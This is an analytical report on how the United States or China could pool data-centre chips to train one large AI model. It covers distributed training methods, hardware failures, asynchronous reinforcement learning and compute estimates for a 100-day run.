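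| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Chips needed for storage | Combined speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 2,000 | 630 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 1,670 | 250 |
| Huawei Atlas A2-2 | 376 | 64 | 2,500 | 950 |
| Huawei Atlas A2-4 | 280 | 32 | 5,000 | 1,400 |

A room with 1,670 H20s could hold the model but would train it very slowly. Matching one campus of 100,000 H100s would take almost 670,000 H20s, each needing space, power and a network connection. Clusters built to serve users may also have weak networks, because a small group of chips can answer a user's question without contacting the rest of the site.

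Small sites have another disadvantage in a pool of mostly large ones. A site with 2,000 H100s processes 1 million tokens in a 10-second step, compared with 50 million at a full campus. Decoupled DiLoCo's weighting formula penalizes small batches as well as small amounts of text, so the small site's updates would get 1/2,500 of the weight of the campus's. Fifty such sites would have as many chips as the campus, but their updates would together get only a fiftieth of the weight. Engineers could change the formula, but gradients from small batches would still be less reliable.

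### Different chips at different sites

If each site trains its own copy of the model, the sites only have to exchange parameters in an agreed format, so chips from different makers never need to communicate directly. Engineers still have to adapt the training program to every kind of chip, but they can leave each site's internal network as it is.

Google tested a simple version of this with a 2-billion-parameter model and eight learners, four on each of two generations of TPU. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lists them as v5e and v5p in its text, but v6e and v5p in its results table. Douillard also gives v6e and v5p in Google's announcement, so that pair is probably right. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of variation to make the test harder.

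| How learners synchronized | Goodput | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight waited for each other | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| No waiting | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| No learner stopped, but the synchronizer briefly waited for late updates | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Goodput is the share of the allotted time that the chips spend on useful training steps. Both methods without blocking reached 100 percent, so the grace window, a short wait for late updates, did not improve goodput. The window did restore the model's quality, because more learners contributed to each merge.

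Even without this method, the operator can handle steady differences in speed fairly easily by giving slower sites less text per step, but unpredictable delays are harder to plan for. A real pool would have much larger differences than Google's test. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the fastest kind of chip processed three times as many tokens per second as the slowest. Both of Google's chips also came from one maker and used the same software, so the test provides little evidence about combining Nvidia and Huawei chips.

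A Chinese project comes closer to the scale of a state training run. *Di-PS*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, describes software that joins separate clusters and lets them train without waiting for each other. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to China's military, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory developed it. They report using it on up to nine clusters with more than 10,000 chips in total, and training a 100-billion-parameter model with only 6 percent overhead compared with a single cluster.

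*Di-PS* also reports that the method coped with frequent failures and with clusters joining and leaving. This is good evidence that Chinese engineers already have practical experience with pooling. But if the chips were as fast as the Atlas A2-2, 10,000 of them would equal about 3,800 H100s, less than half a percent of the running example.

### Two makers' chips in one copy of the model

A state might also need to combine chips from different makers within one copy of the model, for example at a campus that has too few chips of any one kind. This is harder because the chips must exchange data many times per step. Nvidia's communication library can connect different generations of Nvidia chips, but it can't connect them to another maker's chips.

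*HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets chips from different makers send data to each other directly, without copying it through the servers' main memory. It moved data 17 to 19 times as fast as Gloo, an existing library that makes those copies. The software took about 30,000 lines of code and relies on the makers using the same type of network between servers. The researchers trained models with only 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

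Dividing the model is just as difficult. The usual method splits the layers among the kinds of chip, with more for the faster ones. Meng and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model on chips from two makers, but one maker's chips ran out of memory when the 32 layers were divided by speed. When they divided the layers by memory instead, the chips performed 55 trillion useful operations per second, less than either kind achieved separately (70 and 86 trillion). One kind finished its layers early and was idle 59 percent of the time, so the combination delivered only 35 percent of the total speed.

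Better planning can recover most of this loss. Tang and colleagues combined 1,024 chips, 256 of each of their four kinds, to train the 100-billion-parameter model. They gave the early layers, which need the most memory, to the chips with the most memory. The combined group ran at 104 percent of the sum of the four groups' separate speeds. It could exceed 100 percent because lack of memory had slowed some groups when they trained alone.

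That result required a batch four times as large as each group had used. With the original batch size, the combination reached 77 percent. A state whose batches are already near the useful limit should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The most useful test for China would be a large model trained on Nvidia and Huawei chips together, but no public result of that kind seems to exist. Tang and Wang do not name the Chinese chips they used. A state in a hurry would probably do better to keep different makers' chips at separate sites, and to swap chips between campuses only where a site would otherwise be too small.

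### Capacity that comes and goes

A cloud company might lend chips at night, when fewer people use its services, and need them back in the morning. Google simulated this pattern with four permanent learners and up to twelve temporary ones. It kept total computation the same in every run, so extra learners could shorten the run but not add computation to it.

| Extra capacity, available for half of the computing | Time with Decoupled DiLoCo | Time with ordinary training |
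|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Small amounts of extra capacity made ordinary training slower, because training had to stop whenever chips joined. Model quality was about the same in all the runs. The times for Decoupled DiLoCo equal the theoretical best, with no time lost when learners join or leave, so real savings would probably be somewhat smaller.

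A returning site also needs an up-to-date copy of the model and the optimizer's running averages. In the running example, these total 30 trillion numbers, or 480 terabits at 16 bits each. Google's method allows a learner one synchronization interval to catch up, which is 240 seconds in the example if learners exchange every 24 steps. The site would need a 2-terabit-per-second link to finish in time. The transfer would take 53 minutes over the 150-gigabit-per-second circuits that are fast enough for the training itself. A state with slow links could therefore use permanent sites much more easily than temporary ones.

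### How failures add up

If chips fail independently, the average time between failures in a cluster is:

**time between failures = average time between failures of one chip / number of chips**

Google's simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, so among 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. An ordinary training job stops each time, because every chip depends on the results of the others. An "elastic" job can drop the affected group of chips and continue with the rest, but reorganizing still takes tens of seconds. If the chips are divided among eight learners, a failure interrupts only one learner, and each learner has a failure about every three and a half minutes.

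| Arrangement | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 600,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% |
| One elastic job | 88% | 69% | 58% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 96% | 93% |

Douillard's announcement compares 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with 27 percent for conventional training. The 58 percent for elastic training is a fairer comparison, because Google already uses that method. All these figures come from a simulation, and the researchers had only thousands of real chips. When they trained a 5-billion-parameter model with the failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, it scored almost the same as it did without failures.

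One failure per chip per year is probably too pessimistic for well-maintained hardware. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which is about one per chip every six years. At that rate, the million chips in the running example would have a failure every three minutes, about as often as 170,000 chips in Google's simulation. Goodput would then be roughly 88 percent for an elastic job and 98 percent for eight learners. Smuggled or recently moved chips might fail more often.

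The failure rate affects whether a state with good fiber should choose ordinary training. At Google's assumed rate, eight learners get about 1.5 times as much useful time from the chips as one elastic job. That would make up for most or all of the efficiency lost by training separate copies, which the earlier estimates put at a factor of 1 to 1.6. At Meta's rate, the eight learners get only about 1.1 times as much useful time, so ordinary training could still be better.

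The simulation also leaves out some of the worst failures. A power cut or severed cable can disable a whole site. A run split among ten independent learners would then lose a tenth of its capacity, while an ordinary job would stop until it could reorganize. Some faulty chips also keep running but return wrong numbers. Google expected such errors to affect the training of Gemini Ultra every week or two, and they would be more frequent in a larger pool. With newly adapted software, engineers would struggle to tell a faulty chip from a bug.

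### Who runs the machines

Replacing broken parts is the easier task. At one failure per chip per year, each site of 100,000 chips would have about 270 failures a day. If each repair took a technician two hours, the site would need about 70 technicians a day, or 12 at Meta's lower failure rate. A government could probably hire enough contractors, but they would need spare parts and access to the owners' repair records.

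The engineers who know how the clusters and training software work would be much harder to replace. They know which network settings are unusual, which warnings to ignore and how to restart a stalled job, and much of this may not be written down. They also control passwords and encryption keys. Without their help, a government with legal possession of a site might spend weeks learning to run it, and longer if it had to rebuild the software.

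The type of chip determines how many outsiders could help. Many engineers know Nvidia's software, so a state could hire some from other companies. Far fewer people outside Google and Amazon know TPUs and Trainium well enough to fix a large training run. If Google's engineers refused to help, the government might do better with a smaller pool of Nvidia chips than with Google's larger fleet. In China, Huawei could supply specialists for its chips, but DeepSeek's experience shows that their help may not be enough.

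China can compel people to work during a mobilization, whereas American engineers can resign. But people forced to work may not do their best. An unwilling engineer could delay repairs, leave out important details or introduce small errors that look like ordinary hardware faults. The operators would have to test each site's updates before merging them, as some volunteer training networks do with updates from strangers.

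If each site kept its existing staff and software, the state would have to replace fewer people. Separate learners suit this arrangement because each team can run its own cluster and only has to follow common rules for the model, data and updates. If one team refused to cooperate, the pool could continue with the other nine sites. But if the same few people had written the training software for all ten, they could stop the entire run by refusing.

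## Giving different sites different work

A state does not have to use every chip it controls to pretrain one model. AI developers spend most of their research compute on other work, and nearly all of it fits inside a single site. A state could pretrain at its largest campus, or start from a model that a company has already pretrained, and give its other sites jobs that need little contact with each other.

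### What has to travel between sites

Small experiments need the least bandwidth between sites. Before a large run, researchers train many small models to compare settings, and each of these fits at one site. The site receives the code and a copy of the training text once, and sends back only measurements. Thirty trillion tokens take up about 120 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second circuit would deliver in under three hours.

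Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. A site that produces it needs one copy of the model and sends back the text. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10¹² in the running example. At 10 percent utilization, a site with 100,000 H100s would generate 5 million tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, sending them would take only 160 megabits per second. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, has produced synthetic data over the internet in a project called SYNTHETIC-2.

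A site that handles evaluation tests versions of the model as training proceeds. It needs a copy of each version, perhaps once a day, and sends back answers and scores. A site that generates rollouts for reinforcement learning needs new copies much more often.

| Work | What the site receives | How often | What it sends back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Code and training text | Once | Measurements |
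| Synthetic data | A copy of the model | Every few weeks | Text, about 160 megabits per second |
| Evaluation | A copy of the model | Perhaps daily | Answers and scores |
| Rollouts | The latest changes to the model | Every update, or every few | Rollouts and scores |

All of these jobs except experiments involve running a model, which takes much less memory than training one. At 8 bits per parameter, the example's model fills the memory of 125 H100s, and perhaps 200 would be enough to run it. A data center with 400 H100s is far too small to train the model but could generate text with it. H20s, which are poor at training, would also be useful for running it.

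### How asynchronous reinforcement learning works

Most developers of reasoning models use a method called GRPO or something close to it. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 16, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they all have the same score, so the group contributes nothing to training.

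In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the same chips generate a batch of answers, stop to update the model, and then generate more. Many of them sit idle while the longest answers finish. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by using separate chips for generating answers and updating the model, and these can be at different sites.

The training site sends version 1 of the model to the rollout sites. They use it to generate answers, score them and send them back with the probability that version 1 gave each token. While the training site uses these answers to make version 2, the rollout sites keep generating answers with version 1. They switch when version 2 arrives, but by then the training site may be working on version 4.

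Each answer therefore comes from a slightly outdated copy of the model. The training software partly corrects for this by comparing each token's stored probability with its probability under the current model. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes policy lag, the number of updates between the two versions, from policy drift, the difference in their outputs. Drift is what harms training, but lag is easier to measure and control.

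This kind of delay does less harm than a late gradient in pretraining. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) points out that an old copy of the model can still write good answers, and a correct solution to a math problem remains correct after the model changes.

### How far behind a copy can be

In the running example, a copy of the model's 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 80 terabits, which takes about 13 minutes to send at 100 gigabits per second. The rollout sites can pass the copy to each other, so each link has to carry it only once.

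Whether 13 minutes is too long depends on how often the model changes. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes a run in which each update used about 100 million tokens. A site with 100,000 H100s at 30 percent utilization would train on that many in 20 seconds, so it would make about 40 updates in the time it takes to send one full copy of the model.

That is probably too many. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and it learned as well as with fresh answers. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that larger lags slowed early learning in an 8-billion-parameter model. In *GAC* (2026), several standard methods scored 4 to 5 points lower with a lag of 16 updates than with fresh answers. A method that corrected for the lag scored 53.7 percent, compared with 53.8 percent with fresh answers. At 32 updates, uncorrected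 training collapsed.

*DORA* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality with a limit of three steps. Older answers were correct less often, but only because harder problems take longer to answer. The gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it looks at the answers and not at what a model learns from them.

The acceptable lag also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and found that doubling the interval between fresh copies roughly halved the highest safe learning rate. This helps explain why INTELLECT-2, the model that Jaghouar and colleagues trained, tolerated answers that were two steps old, or at least 16 updates, since each step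 contained eight. Its learning rate was very low, a tenth of the rate in some comparable experiments.

Song and colleagues also found that an unstable run can improve for a long time before it collapses, and that lowering the learning rate may only postpone the collapse. A state that tested its setup for a week could therefore miss a problem that would ruin the run in its second month.

The easiest way to keep copies up to date is to send only the parameters that have changed. Trainers usually keep a precise 32-bit copy of the model but run it with 16-bit numbers, which record only two or three significant digits. A parameter of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit version changes, and a typical reinforcement learning update moves it by about 0.000003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026)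 found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit values stayed the same from one update to the next. Sending only the changed values reduced traffic more than 100-fold and gave the rollout chips exactly the same model as a full transfer would. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar reduction.

| What the training site sends | Link speed | Time | Updates made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 8-bit copy | 100 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 40 |
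| Full 8-bit copy | 1 terabit per second | 80 seconds | 4 |
| Changed 16-bit values only | 100 gigabits per second | 16 seconds | Less than 1 |
| Changed 16-bit values only | 10 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 8 |

With this method, one rented circuit per site is enough. The small data center in the last row, which has an ordinary business connection, would fall at least eight updates behind. Miahi and Belilovsky cite eight as the most that is advisable, so a state would do better to use such sites for synthetic data.

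With a fast enough link, most of the lag comes from writing the answers. The state would face this problem even with all its chips in one building. At 50 tokens per second, a 10,000-token answer takes 200 seconds, or ten updates in the running example. Writing and testing software can take the model much longer. The state could use larger batches, so that the model changes less often, or switch to a newer copy of the model in the middle of an answer.

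### Runs that have worked this way

INTELLECT-2 was the first large test over the internet. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on math and programming problems over two weeks in 2025. A central cluster updated the model, while contributed machines, more than 800 by Epoch AI's count, generated the answers. Each round used 16 answers to each of 256 problems.

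Sending the 62-gigabyte model to everyone took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Contributors then needed 22 to 29 minutes to return enough checked answers, while the central cluster took 21 or 22 minutes to train on a batch. Jaghouar and colleagues report that, because these stages overlapped, the training chips were rarely idle. The contributors did 4 to 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster.

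INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B. It scored 78.8 to QwQ-32B's 76.6 on a 2024 math competition and 67.8 to 66.1 on a programming test, but did worse at following instructions, with 81.5 to 83.4. QwQ-32B had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run is therefore good evidence that the communication works, but weak evidence of how much a model can learn this way. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

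Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has since used the method for a commercial product. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with 1 trillion parameters, on chips in three regions. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts. After every training step, the training cluster uploaded a few gigabytes of changes to ordinary cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded the changes from there, so it needed no direct connection to the training cluster. Some supporting services failed completely at times, but the training job kept running.

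The score on Cursor's own programming test rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 percent for Composer 2, and on Terminal-Bench, a public test, from 47.3 to 61.7. Some of the gain came from additional pretraining on code. Fireworks AI, which ran the rollout clusters, argues in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* that small updates make it possible to use scattered chips that would otherwise go unused. Fireworks sells this service, but Composer 2 supports its claim. Neither company has published how many chips the run used, so it does not show that the method works with hundreds of thousands.

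A state's rollout sites would probably have different kinds of chips, which give slightly different results for the same calculation. In a model with many experts, a tiny difference can send a token to another expert. Cursor's engineers recorded which experts the rollout chips used for each token, so that the training chips could use the same ones. If the example's model had 60 layers with eight active experts in each, this record would take up almost a kilobyte per token. The training site would then receive about 40 gigabits per second in total, which is still manageable.

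Fanucci and El Hassani let contributors choose their own chips and number formats. The training software replaced the tokens that its own copy of the model would not have chosen, about 1.2 percent of those it trained on. Over 11 days and 158 updates, a 9-billion-parameter model improved on all eight held-out tests. Their company runs the network, and the model was about a thousand times smaller than the one in the running example. Still, mixed hardware seems to be a much smaller obstacle for rollouts than for pretraining.

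### How much of a pool could work over weak links

Published information on how developers divide their compute is incomplete, and most of it covers spending rather than operations. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, only 9.6 percent of it on the final training runs of released models. The figure was 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published financial accounts before going public. The three companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, other research and models they never released.

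Serving users takes additional compute, which made up about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training that year and $2.7 billion on serving.

The split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning varies widely. DeepSeek reported that post-training its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, took more than a tenth as much compute as pretraining it. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. Within reinforcement learning, most chips generate rollouts. Fanucci and El Hassani cite recent large runs in which 80 to 84 percent of the chips did so, including a Microsoft AI run that used 4,096 of its 4,864 chips this way.

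These figures give a rough range for a national pool.

| What the pool does | Share that can work over weak links |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | 80–84% |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, with equal chip time | 40–42% |
| The mix of research and training at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai | 77–90% |

The last row probably overstates the share. The annual figures don't show the weeks when a developer puts its largest clusters on a final run, and some unreleased models may have needed several linked sites. The two stages in the middle row also happen in sequence, so while some sites pretrained the new model, the others could generate synthetic data with an older one but could not yet generate rollouts with the new one.

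In the running example, the rollout figures imply one training site for every four or five rollout sites. The remaining four or five sites could run experiments, generate synthetic data and test the model. No two sites would have to train together, so the state could begin with rented circuits without waiting for dedicated fiber. The rollout sites would also look to outsiders much like data centers serving customers.

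If the state wanted all ten sites on reinforcement learning, it would need two training sites, which would have to combine their updates. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a form of DiLoCo for this purpose, and it matched ordinary DiLoCo on four models while sending much less data. At the scale of the running example, the two sites would exchange about 19 terabits every eight updates, slightly more than one 100-gigabit circuit can carry. The largest model they tested had only 7 billion parameters, so this estimate is a long extrapolation.

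### When other work can replace pretraining

Giving sites different work can make the finished model much better, but it doesn't make the pretraining run any larger. If ten sites do different work, one site still pretrains the base model, with a tenth of the compute of a pooled run.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that the improvements came from more reinforcement learning. If so, OpenAI stayed near the frontier for more than a year without a larger base model. But Kourabi and Patel are outside analysts, and OpenAI publishes little about its training.

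The evidence from open models is easier to check. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes further training of the base model of Z.ai's GLM-4.5 Air. The resulting model beat Z.ai's own finished version on every test and beat GLM-4.5, which is three times as large, on many. Prime Intellect also trained it on ready-made example answers, so not all of the gain came from rollouts.

These successes are mostly in math and programming, where a program can check the answer, and they can be narrow. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains that a smaller model can compete because the company trains all of it for one task, software engineering inside Cursor. A state might accept such a narrow model for finding software vulnerabilities. Microsoft AI (2026) credits its model's broad knowledge to pretraining and its reasoning to reinforcement learning,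 so a state would have less reason to accept a narrow model if it wanted broad scientific ability.

Reinforcement learning also depends on what the base model can already do. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. If it solves the problem once in ten attempts, about four groups in five are useful. A better base model can therefore make the same rollout chips hundreds of times more productive on hard problems. Extra rollouts help most on tasks the model sometimes solves, and are a poor substitute for pretraining on tasks it almost never solves.

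Experiments can also replace pretraining compute by finding more efficient methods. A method that needs 20 percent less compute for the same result would shorten a 100-day run to 80 days. But the state has to find the method before the run starts, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that testing whether a method works at scale often takes a lot of compute. A state that has taken over leading developers inherits the results of their past experiments, so it would gain less from new ones than a state starting from scratch. In a 100-day program, it might reasonably skip most new experiments.

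Synthetic data could supply some of the text that the pooled run lacks. The shortfall is about 400 trillion tokens if the state starts with as much text as Llama 4 Behemoth used. Generating that much would take all ten sites 93 days at 5 million tokens per second each, almost as long as the training run itself. A model with a tenth of the active parameters could do it in about nine days, but its text might be worse. Developers also disagree about whether to use synthetic text at all, and Microsoft AI left it out of pretraining.

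Nobody has published a frontier-scale experiment that compares, on a wide range of tasks, a model trained mostly with pretraining and one trained mostly with reinforcement learning using the same total compute. Without one, there is no reliable way to calculate how much pretraining compute a chip generating rollouts can replace. Such a chip may be more useful than one doing pretraining when the tasks are checkable and the existing model is strong, but it may add almost nothing for general knowledge or for problems the model almost never solves.

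## Estimating the run a state could mount

A state that wants to pretrain one large model can estimate the size of the run from its national chip stock, by taking off what it would lose at each stage:

**pooled run = running chips × share obtained × share at usable sites × peak speed × utilization × goodput × training efficiency × time**

Running chips are those installed and working inside the country, counted in H100-equivalents. The share obtained is the fraction of these that the government can take from their current users within a few months. The share at usable sites is the fraction of the obtained chips at sites that, by the time the run starts, can hold the model, run the training software and exchange updates with the other sites. Training efficiency compares the pool with a single cluster. If the pool needs 1.3 times as much computing to train an equally good model, its efficiency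 is 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

The result is the amount of computing that one large cluster would need to produce the same model. The estimates below assume a 100-day run and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent, using 16-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double every estimate.

### Counting each loss once

An analyst can easily subtract the same loss twice. Epoch AI's estimate that 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States is based on where chips are located, so it already excludes American companies' chips abroad. The number of running chips already excludes those awaiting installation, so the analyst shouldn't also lower the share of running chips the state obtains to account for them.

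An analyst can leave out small sites, which lowers the share of chips at usable sites, or include them, which lowers training efficiency because the pool then trains many more copies of the model. Lowering both figures for the same sites would count the loss twice.

The estimate should also include only one penalty for slow links, because a pool either loses time waiting for data exchanges in ordinary training or risks a worse model in low-communication training.

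Some published figures for "utilization" can also mislead, because they measure things that don't belong in the formula. ChinaTalk assumes that only about 20 percent of China's chips are working at a given moment, which affects how many are free but not how fast they train. Epoch AI finds that large data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, which measures electricity and not useful arithmetic.

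### The inputs

The world's stock of AI chips has grown so fast that totals for the end of 2025 are now far too low. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of the total, so all makers shipped about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales then grew at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reports, total sales rose from 20 million by the end of 2025 to 33 million by mid-2026 and 42 million by the end of September.

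If installation takes two quarters, chips sold by mid-2026 should be running by the end of the year. If it takes one quarter, chips sold by September should be running by then too. The American share of these chips would be between 24 and 30 million.

Data on individual sites roughly agree. Epoch AI tracks 99 large data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. The five largest hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, so all 99 would hold about 17 million if the rest are similar. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that a slightly smaller set of 86 sites accounted for 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September. If the 99 sites have about the same share, the world total is just under 40 million. This check is only partly independent, because Epoch AI presumably used its own sales data to calculate the 44 percent.

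China's stock has grown more slowly. Estimates for the end of 2025 ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, with ChinaTalk's median at about 1.8 million. According to Voronoi, Huawei shipped 132,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Three more quarters at that rate, plus output from smaller Chinese makers, would bring the central estimate to about 2.3 million. The high estimate of 3.5 million assumes Huawei made 4 percent as much as Nvidia, the most Epoch AI expects. Further smuggling in 2026 would raise all of these estimates.

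The share of the country's AI chips that the American government could obtain depends on how much disruption it would accept. Setting aside a tenth of the capacity of Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave would yield about 5 percent of the national stock. The chips that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used for research and training made up about 20 percent of those running in the United States at the end of 2025, if all of the three labs' chips were in the country. The three largest owners hold roughly half of the stock.

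Nobody has published a breakdown of China's chips by owner, so the best available guide is the chips' origin. About 25 percent of the domestic stock was legally imported. About 50 percent was made in China, and officials could trace those chips through their makers. Together these two groups make up about 75 percent of the stock, and the rest was smuggled.

Beijing might be able to take half the stock without stopping much work. ChinaTalk calculates that China's AI services need about 431,000 H100-equivalents and its training about 128,000. It reaches its total of 2.8 million by assuming that most chips are in reserve, in transit or between jobs, so the total's close match with its separate count of chips is not evidence that the chips are busy. But that assumption is based on conversations and common estimates, not measurements.

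Site size and software limit how many of these chips can join the run. Nvidia chips make up about two thirds of the world's capacity, so an American pool that used only them would keep about 65 percent of its capacity. If those chips were also split between large and small sites in the same proportions as the world's stock, only about 30 percent would be usable. The high value of 90 percent assumes that the government picks large sites, gets every maker's chips working and loses one site in ten.

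Chinese sites are smaller. The two largest in Epoch AI's data are Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, with 130,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's Horinger site, with 81,000 (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*). Together they hold about 9 percent of the central estimate of the stock. The low value for the share at large sites, 20 percent, allows for about as much again at sites that Epoch AI has missed. The central value, 40 percent, is close to the worldwide share. The high value, 60 percent, is Beijing's target for the share of new capacity in its hub regions.

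Hanso (2025) reports that in 2023 China had 633 hyperscale and large data centers and 60 "intelligent computing centers". Many of the 633 probably have few AI chips, but if the country's chips were spread evenly over all of them, each would hold only about 3,300 H100-equivalents, barely enough to train one copy of the running example's model.

For the United States, the utilization range is 30 to 50 percent, which Epoch AI gives as typical. The Chinese values are 10 percentage points lower because Chinese chips rely on software that Epoch AI calls "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". The goodput values come from Google's simulation of eight learners at two failure rates. The low estimate of training efficiency uses the 1.6-fold penalty that Epoch AI's rule gives for ten learners, and the high estimate uses the 5 percent loss of ordinary training over fast links.

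| Factor | United States: low, central, high | China: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|
| Running chips (million H100-equivalents) | 24, 27, 30 | 1.9, 2.3, 3.5 |
| Share obtained | 5%, 20%, 50% | 25%, 50%, 75% |
| Share of those at usable sites | 30%, 65%, 90% | 20%, 40%, 60% |
| Chips in the run (million H100-equivalents) | 0.36, 3.5, 13.5 | 0.1, 0.46, 1.6 |
| Utilization | 30%, 40%, 50% | 20%, 30%, 40% |
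| Goodput | 88%, 95%, 98% | 88%, 95%, 98% |
| Training efficiency | 0.62, 0.77, 0.95 | 0.62, 0.77, 0.95 |
| 100-day run (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁶, 9 × 10²⁷, 5 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10²⁵, 9 × 10²⁶, 5 × 10²⁷ |

### What the estimates imply

In the central cases, the United States could mount a run about ten times as large as China's. This gap is slightly smaller than the gap between their chip stocks, because the Chinese government could probably obtain a larger share of the chips in its country.

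The extreme cases are unlikely, since all the factors would have to be low, or all high, at once. If the factors vary independently and errors combine in the usual way, the likely range is about 2 × 10²⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the United States and 3 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ for China. The factors are not fully independent, though, because a government that could obtain only a few chips would choose the best sites.

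For the United States, the size of the run depends most on the share of chips the government obtains. Going from the low to the high estimate of that share changes the size tenfold, compared with threefold for the share of chips at usable sites, 1.7-fold for utilization and 1.5-fold for training efficiency. For China, the share obtained and the share at usable sites each change it threefold. In both countries, the training method gets most of the technical attention but matters less than how many chips the government is willing and able to take.

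In Epoch AI's late November data, the largest single site is SpaceX's Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. At the utilization and goodput in the central estimate for the United States, it could complete a run of 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The American pool in that estimate has 2.4 times as many chips but would do only 1.8 times as much effective training. In the low estimate, the pool would do about a tenth as much as Colossus 2, so a government in that position should take over Colossus 2 instead.

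A government could also do better by using a few large campuses than by collecting chips from many sites. Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, Meta's Prometheus campus and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta mainly use Nvidia chips and together hold about 4 million H100-equivalents. With the central values for the other factors, the four could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than the central pool. The government would need to deal with only four chip owners, plus OpenAI and other tenants.

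China has more to gain from pooling, relative to its largest site. Zhangbei alone could manage about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the central estimate for the pool is 2.7 times as much. But even the high estimate for China only about equals what Colossus 2 could do by itself.

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, the largest known run in July 2025, used around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The central estimate for the American run is about 22 times that size, and for the Chinese run about twice. Developers have trained larger models since, but they rarely publish how much compute they used. If frontier runs kept growing about fivefold a year, the largest would reach roughly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The American run would then only match the frontier, and the Chinese run would be about a ninth of that size.

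Beijing would do little to close this gap by including its small sites. If it spread all 1.15 million chips in the central case across 230 sites of 5,000 each, efficiency would be about 0.35 under Epoch AI's rule. The run would be only 12 percent larger than one that left the small sites out, and this estimate relies on a very long extrapolation.

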